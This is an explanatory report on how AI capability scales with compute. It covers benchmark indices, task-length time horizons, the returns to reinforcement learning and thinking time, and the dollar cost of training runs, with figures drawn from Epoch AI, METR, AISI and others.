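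Better methods, above all training models to reason at length before answering, shifted the whole curve and produced most of the rise in scores. GPT-4o scored 49 percent in May 2024, and the leading models passed 90 percent about eighteen months later. On these curves, that gain would have taken at least 10,000 times the compute, but training compute growing fivefold a year rises only about 11-fold in that time.

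### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Each benchmark is informative for only a few years at most, because it covers a limited range of difficulty. GPT-2 and much better models all score near zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho and colleagues joined such tests into a single scale, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that every score follows

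score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve. C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty (these are not the compute and data of the scaling formulas). A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. The slope α is large for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard, and small for one whose questions range widely.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88 percent on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the hard benchmark must be 2 units more difficult. If model B is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88 percent, its capability is 2 units above A's and 4 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so it would score 98 percent on the easy one. The easy benchmark alone could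 hardly distinguish B from a still stronger model, but the combined scale can.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not use release dates or training compute, so the fit does not assume that capability is related to either. The capability of the best available models rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

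That average combines a slower period and a faster one. The best fit with one break puts growth at 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, and Epoch AI later found a similar acceleration, 90 percent, at the same date on its published index. The rise of reasoning models is the most likely cause. But new benchmarks in those years concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models do best, so part of the acceleration may come from the choice of tests.

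### What a tenfold step adds to the index

To separate compute from better methods, Ho and colleagues looked within families of models that share the same training recipe. They fitted

C = k ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP and b captures the quality of the methods. They had enough data for three families, each with four models. The slope k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168. A tenfold step multiplies F by 10 and so adds 0.168 × ln(10) = 0.39 units, about 70 percent of a year's progress at the frontier.

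If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.27 units a year. Ho and colleagues attribute another 0.30 units a year to algorithms. The sum is close to the observed 0.55 because they calculated the contribution of algorithms by subtracting that of compute from the total.

The average comes from twelve models, none of which is a reasoning model or was trained on more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A tenfold increase in training compute adds between 0.28 and 0.46 units, depending on the model family. The value for LLaMA 3.1 is well below the other two, and Ho and colleagues could not identify why.

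Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper puts these two models 0.84 units apart, so one unit equals about 24 points, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9. That is less than half of the 20 points per tenfold increase that the index's recent growth over time seemed to suggest.

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points higher than GPT-5's. At 9 points per step, that gain would have taken about 400 times the compute if methods had not changed. GPT-5 came out only fifteen months earlier, so most of the gain must have come from something other than larger training runs.

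On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The original method found the single set of values that best matched the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that uses Bayesian statistics to find a range of plausible values for each model, which gives better-justified error bars and allows direct comparisons between models. Both methods use the same logistic curve.

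Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses two equally difficult benchmarks to show the effect of the slope. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. At 9 points per tenfold step, that takes about 1.4 steps on ARC-AGI and nearly 4 on WeirdML. Progress would look sudden on ARC-AGI and gradual on WeirdML, even if capability grew at a constant rate.

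Scores of exactly 100 percent are a problem for the new method because its logistic curve reaches 100 percent only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of cutoff affects the results. A score of 99.9 percent means odds of 999 to 1, while 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1.

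### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

An index score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon, which is usually the length of task at which a model succeeds in half its attempts.

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks and records their times. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate, with human time on a logarithmic axis. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third,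 with mixed results on the rest.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not the time the AI spends on it, which is usually much shorter. METR also warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do any two hours of a professional's work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times start without background knowledge of the project.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (about 3.3-fold growth a year), perhaps faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early-2026 update, estimated the newer pace at about tenfold a year. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable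 share of compute spending.

METR's latest figures do not show that slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, again tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR had to measure this with new, harder tasks because results above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the tests that measure them can saturate like any other benchmark.

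The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Delay estimates depend on the growth rate, which stays the same when every horizon is multiplied by the same factor.

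Horizons on real work may be far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. If that continues, calculations based on METR's tasks will overstate how quickly extra compute lengthens the real tasks AI can complete.

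### How a logarithm becomes a power law

Capability can grow with the logarithm of compute while task length grows as a power of it. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well, accounting for 85 percent of the variation. Their formula, with the horizon H in minutes, is

H = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives a horizon of about three hours, somewhat above METR's measurement. Substituting C = k ln(F) + b makes the exponential cancel the logarithm:

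H = constant × F^(3.69k)

With k = 0.168, the exponent is 0.62. This is the elasticity of task length with respect to compute, so one percent more compute lengthens tasks by about 0.62 percent, and ten times the compute multiplies their length by 10^0.62, or about 4.2.

A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model must get every one right. At 90 percent reliability per step, the model has even odds of completing about 7 steps in a row. At 95 percent, the number rises to about 14, and at 99 percent to about 69. Near the top of an S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly a fixed fraction of the remaining errors, which barely changes the score on single steps but multiplies the length of task the model can finish. This calculation is only a rough guide, because models can notice and repair mistakes in real tasks.

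Other estimates of the elasticity differ somewhat. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecasting model uses 0.454. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plotted METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and got 0.694, or 0.509 for four GPT models alone.

| Source | Elasticity | Ten times the compute lengthens tasks by | Compute needed to double task length |
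|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 0.454 | 2.8 times | 4.6 times |
| Forum post, GPT models only | 0.509 | 3.2 times | 3.9 times |
| Index, average of three families | 0.62 | 4.2 times | 3.1 times |
| Forum post, all models | 0.694 | 4.9 times | 2.7 times |

The forum estimate is probably too high because its data, as its author acknowledges, cannot separate the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress. Qwen2-72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks. The index estimate avoids most of this problem by comparing models within families, but the families give different results. LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 2.8 times per tenfold step, the same as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's figure, while LLaMA 2 gives 5.5. A range of about three to four seems most reasonable, though the higher figures are still possible.

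Growth in training compute accounts for between about a third and a half of the recent growth in task length on a logarithmic scale, depending on the estimate. A fivefold yearly increase in compute would multiply the length of tasks models can complete by 2.1 to 3.1 a year, while METR measures a tenfold yearly increase. The comparison is rough because the elasticities come mostly from models that predate heavy use of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when answering.

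### Is the return logarithmic, or only the scale?

No measure of AI capability has a natural unit, so another scale could replace the Epoch Capabilities Index, just as odds could replace Elo ratings in chess. Physics gives a reason to treat each degree of temperature as equal to the next, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that the step from 130 to 140 on the index is as large as the step from 140 to 150. The logistic curve sets those intervals, and Ho and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and rough fit.

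A change of variables makes the difficulty plain. Let Q = e^C and P = e^D. The index formula then becomes

score = Q^α / (Q^α + P^α)

This version predicts the same score as the other for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour either one. But Q is a power law in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies Q by about 1.5 instead of adding a fixed amount, and Q grows by 73 percent a year at the frontier. Someone who called Q "capability" could describe the same data as steady exponential progress.

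Task length has the advantage that hours mean something outside the test, but measuring progress in hours gives odd results. Frontier task length grew by 26 hours between March 2025 and November 2026, after growing by about one hour in the whole earlier history of AI. Few people would say that those twenty months brought 26 times as much progress as all the years before.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a constant rate,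 its time horizon would seem to rise quickly through the first range and more slowly through the second. An elasticity fitted across both ranges combines these two rates.

Changing the capability scale does not change estimates of costs or delays, as long as the new scale ranks models in the same order. If one model needs ten times the compute of another to reach GPT-5's level, or a cut in compute means a developer matches a given model six months later, those figures are the same on every such scale. But the scale does affect how much capability the developer appears to lose in the meantime, and whether the returns to compute are "diminishing". To answer those questions, we have to specify what the capability is for and value it in some outside unit, such as money or lives saved.

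### When single tasks scale irregularly

A smooth average trend can hide erratic results on individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data on how performance on particular tasks changes as models improve at predicting text. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. In the rest, it jumped, got worse, moved up and down or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

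The jumps had already caused a dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too.

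Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are correct. As accuracy per digit rises from 60 to 70, 80 and 90 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6 to 2.8, 11 and 35 percent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic largely turned into smooth curves.

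This explanation is convincing for arithmetic but doesn't cover everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. The all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters, because a program that is 90 percent correct may not run, and an attacker who completes nine of ten steps has not broken in.

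Averaging many tasks removes much of the irregularity because the jumps come at different levels of compute. This is one reason the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise steadily while its components do not. Even whole benchmarks depart from the index's predictions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability implied, and that several scored lower on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer or government can therefore use the index to estimate how long a cut in compute would delay general capability, but not to predict when a particular skill will arrive. For a dangerous skill, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, the estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more in compute, in either direction.

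## Returns to reinforcement learning and to thinking time

Developers use compute for pretraining, for reinforcement learning afterwards, and for the reasoning a model does each time it answers. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of each kind of compute, but at different rates, so no single logarithmic curve relates scores to total compute. On the mathematics exam for which OpenAI published figures, ten times the thinking time added about 30 points, and ten times the reinforcement learning added about 15. Later experiments suggest that the gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the training method, the model and the supply of practice problems.

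### Two slopes from one pair of charts

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Thinking time is the amount of text, in tokens, that the finished model writes while working towards an answer. In its announcement of o1, OpenAI plotted accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for each, but put no numbers on the compute axes.

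*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) worked out the slopes anyway. The two plots share a vertical axis, and Ord judged that both horizontal axes cover almost exactly two tenfold steps. A version that OpenAI published with relative numbers on the axes confirms this. Over those two steps, accuracy climbs from about 20 to 80 percent with more thinking time (30 points per step), but only from about 33 to 66 percent with more reinforcement learning (16.5 points per step). Ord treats the reinforcement learning slope as half the thinking-time slope, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the thinking time or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

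The 10,000 figure is rounded. At exactly 16.5 points per step, the climb takes 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times the compute. OpenAI's launch video for o3 showed a longer curve, for another version of the exam, that rises from about 26 to 88 percent over four steps. At that curve's slope, the same climb would take about 7,400 times the compute.

Ord also compared how many tokens models need to reach the same scores. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 needs about a third as many tokens. This is expected if a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth half a tenfold step of thinking time, which is a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10). GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3, but Ord has no separate figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning, so that comparison is consistent with the pattern but doesn't confirm it.

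The slope for thinking time is better supported than the slope for reinforcement learning. Ord found a similar slope for thinking time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the AIME and with several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, although some models level off below 80 percent on some benchmarks. The slope for reinforcement learning comes from one company's models on one exam. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI advised caution about the 10,000 figure because it is based on so few data points. It also said that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it cost so little, and that better algorithms and practice tasks have probably steepened the slope since.

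### Exchange rates between the three kinds of compute

Ord extended the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, had estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in thinking time. Combining this with the slopes from OpenAI's charts gives three increases of equal value:

| Kind of compute | Multiplied by | Tenfold steps |
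|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 | 2 |
| Thinking time | 1,000 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | 6 |

Written as a formula, the score is

S = a + k × (3 log₁₀ P + 2 log₁₀ T + log₁₀ R)

where P is pretraining compute, T is thinking time per answer, R is reinforcement-learning compute, and k is the gain from ten times the reinforcement learning.

These weights are rough because both earlier studies predate reasoning models. The formula also wrongly treats the three terms as independent. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Anthropic probably used as its starting point. When both models used the same number of tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. A developer that does less reinforcement learning therefore also gets a smaller return from thinking time.

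Pretraining also affects the return to reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where experiments need little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, and compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Until the puzzles became too easy, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles a model solved at the first attempt by a fixed amount. That amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, followed the same pattern.

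In the chess models, the best share of training compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 to 28 percent as the budget grew. Ord's weights imply a similar share. With logarithmic returns, the gain from an extra unit of compute is proportional to a stage's slope divided by the compute that stage already gets, so the best split is in proportion to the slopes. Slopes of 3 and 1 would give reinforcement learning a quarter of the training compute. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the chess models were tiny and Ord's weights come from a chain of unrelated estimates.

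### Why early reinforcement learning was cheap

A poor slope matters little while the amount to be multiplied is small. If reinforcement learning costs a fraction r of pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r):

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining cost | Total before | Total after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
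| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total cost of training by 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase brings the same gain in score but multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

Companies moved down this table quickly. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. By July 2025, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that the two were about equal for its Grok 4 model. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that reinforcement-learning compute had grown about a millionfold across the industry while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would multiply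 the cost by a million. He therefore expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which further gains from reinforcement learning would no longer be cheap.

### What controlled experiments found

Outsiders cannot tell what else changed between the points on a company's chart. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, varied one thing at a time. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and described the results with an S-curve:

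s = s₀ + (A − s₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here s is the share of test problems the model solves, s₀ is its starting level and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. Unlike the S-curves for benchmark scores, this one can level off far below 100 percent.

The study's longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. That curve had a ceiling of 64.5 percent, while a power law fitted to the same half had a ceiling of 100 percent. With the curve's fitted values (B = 1.70 and M of about 10,900 GPU-hours), the model had made 46 percent of its possible gain after 10,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent after 100,000. Another tenfold increase could add at most the remaining 2 percent of that gain.

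This ceiling applies to one model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 50,000 problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison by using a more precise number format in the model's last layer, and from 61 to 64.5 percent by allowing longer reasoning. A larger model had a ceiling of 71 percent and overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Many other changes to the method affected how fast a model approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling. OpenAI's curve stayed fairly straight over four tenfold steps, perhaps because the company kept adding problems and improving its methods.

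Early results do not show when a run will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line in log compute and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were nearly indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened. Both fits predicted mathematics scores better than coding or planning scores. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that gains on a much larger model rise with the logarithm of the number of training steps and carry over to tasks the model was not trained on.

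### What longer thinking buys

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the return to thinking time for agents, which work through a task by running commands and reading the output. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved results on two software-engineering benchmarks by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of AISI's own hacking tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

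AISI also estimated that the best models' time horizon on the hacking tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Task length therefore grew sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, an elasticity of ln 7 / ln 20, or 0.65. At that rate, ten times the thinking time multiplies task length by about 4.5, compared with estimates of about three to five for ten times the training compute. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's set takes people 12 hours.

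Longer tasks need more tokens, so a lower token limit rules out the longest tasks first. AISI compared the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on each task, and found that doubling the time a person needs raised the token count by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours.

How far the gains continue depends on the task. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the logarithm of thinking time, with no observed plateau. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. Longer thinking can also make results worse, as in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), where two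 open models with 32 billion parameters did worse on the AIME beyond about 12,000 tokens.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long sessions with starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt with odds of ten to one, which equals 400 points on the Elo scale. In tests with up to 100 million tokens, agents kept improving as sessions grew longer, but at the largest budgets every system gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that stage, dividing the tokens among several shorter sessions would work better, provided someone can tell which result is best.

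Better training reduces the thinking a model needs. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of physical circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's research on scaling, argues in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that a larger model can be cheaper per answer because it needs less thinking. But tokens from a better model often cost more. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, but the cost fell only about threefold. Across tasks, it estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

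### Did the cheap gains run out in 2026?

In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He estimated that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that.

Progress did not slow in 2026. METR's time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November. Ord had allowed that these horizons might keep rising because companies were paying for more thinking time, but AISI's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. With the limit held at 2.5 million tokens, the horizon on AISI's hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in 2026, then clearly exceeded that trend. A fixed number of tokens is not quite a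 fixed amount of compute, because a larger model does more calculation per token, but the newer models still achieved more within the same token limit.

Ord's forecast also assumed that gains from pretraining had stalled, which was a reasonable reading of OpenAI's recent history. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came entirely from later stages of training. But SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so gains from that stage could resume.

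The forecast for 2026 was therefore wrong about overall progress, but the results that year did not directly test the slope for reinforcement learning, because companies rarely disclose how much compute their new models used for it. The cost calculation still holds. A company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining must raise its total training spending 5.5-fold to get the gain from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, unless better methods or a better base model provide the same gain, as they evidently did in 2026. Ord's more important prediction, for 2027 and later, has yet to be tested.

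### What a cut saves and what it loses

A developer pays for training once per model and for thinking time with every answer. Halving reinforcement learning compute saves money once and, at about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, lowers the model's AIME score by about 4.5 points. Halving thinking time lowers the score by about 9 points but saves money on every answer.

Whether a developer saves money by replacing some reinforcement learning with longer thinking time depends on how much the model is used. Suppose reinforcement learning for a model costs R, and answering queries over its lifetime costs Q. Halving the reinforcement learning saves 0.5R. On Ord's exchange rate, the developer can recover the lost points by multiplying thinking time by the square root of 2, which adds 0.41Q. This loses money if Q is more than about 1.2 times R. Ord notes that the leading companies already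 spend more on running their models than on training them, so the exchange would usually lose money for a popular model. It could save money for a model that only a few researchers use.

Thinking time is also easier to cut selectively than training. A company can shorten it for simple questions, keep it for hard ones and restore it the same day, whereas a cut in training stays with a model until the company trains it further or replaces it. The company may also be able to cut some thinking time without making answers worse. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during training, and the model learned to solve problems on tests such as the AIME with far fewer tokens.

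The abilities affected also depend on which kind of compute is cut. On AISI's hacking tasks, an elasticity of 0.65 means that halving the token limit shortens the time horizon by about a third, while the same cut might make no difference on HealthBench. Less reinforcement learning mainly hurts skills whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Less pretraining weakens the base model and, if the chess results carry over, reduces what each further step of reinforcement learning adds.

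A developer that must cut training can compensate with longer thinking on the problems that matter most. By Ord's weights, four times the thinking time would offset halving both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A company could easily afford that for a few important research problems, but doing it for every user would quadruple the cost of every answer.

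## What each step costs in dollars, and what it is worth

A tenfold step in compute costs ten times as much if a developer buys it today. But because chips and algorithms improve, at typical rates the same step costs about 2.4 times today's bill a year later. Frontier models still get more expensive, because developers add compute faster than its price falls. Whether the next step pays for itself depends on how much more valuable longer and harder tasks are. So far, revenue has grown at least as fast as training costs.

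### From FLOP to dollars

Most estimates start from the price of renting a chip for an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is its peak speed. The fraction of that speed a training run achieves is called utilisation. At 30 percent utilisation, an H100 does about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 94 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $187 million.

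Outsiders rarely know the utilisation or the price. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run would cost between $120 million and $560 million. For reinforcement learning they assume only 5 to 20 percent utilisation, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently. Each FLOP costs three times as much at 10 percent utilisation as at 30 percent, so reinforcement learning can account for a larger share of the cost than of the compute.

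A developer that owns its chips can use them again after the run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore charge each run only for the value the hardware loses while it is in use. They assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year, as newer chips offer more computation per dollar. For a short run this gives roughly

cost = value of the hardware × 0.32 × days / 365

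A 90-day run on new hardware worth $1 billion costs about $79 million by this formula, before energy. The hardware behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the training run cost $40 million, including energy. The purchase price matters to a company deciding whether it can afford to compete, while the cost of the run matters to one that already has the chips. Estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high as those for owned hardware, partly because large developers that rent usually negotiate private rates.

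Chips account for only about half of the hardware cost. According to Cottier and colleagues, the rest of the server multiplies the price of a chip by about 1.64, and networking multiplies the result by 1.23, bringing the total to about twice the price of the chip. Energy is a small part of the cost of a step. If each chip in the rented run above draws one kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs $7.5 million, or 4 percent of the bill. Getting enough power to one site can still be difficult.

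### How fast the bills have grown

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models, each among the ten that used the most compute when it came out. The cost of the final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Estimating cost from rental prices gives almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips raises the growth rate to about 2.9-fold. Google does not sell these chips, so their cost is harder to estimate.

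Extending the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year from GPT-4's training cost of $40 million in March 2023 gives about $500 million for early 2026 and $1 billion for the start of 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts the compute for current frontier runs at about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. The match is partly luck, since the choice between owned and rented hardware alone can change an estimate by a factor of two. Epoch AI's newer growth rate of 3.5-fold a year would give $1.5 billion for early 2026.

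Total spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of single training runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals include the cost of answering customers' queries, so they are a poor measure of training costs on their own.

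### The full bill for a step

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the rental rate used above, that is under $190 million per model, or about half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Even if the true cost were several times higher, almost all of that spending would still go to other things.

Much of a developer's compute spending goes to experiments. Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Using press reports of OpenAI's finances, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion in 2024 on research compute, which includes experiments and final training runs, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for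 the last quarter.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million. The final runs for all the models OpenAI released over about a year cost roughly $500 million in total, a tenth of its spending on research compute.

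Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public:

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while staff fix faults or wait for the next test, so final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

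Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller overhead, with total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run. Their figure, based mostly on models from 2020 to 2022, covers the work behind one model. Epoch AI's figure covers a whole company, including failed projects and research for later models. The company-wide figure is the better guide to the cost of a step, because a developer cannot know in advance which experiments it could skip.

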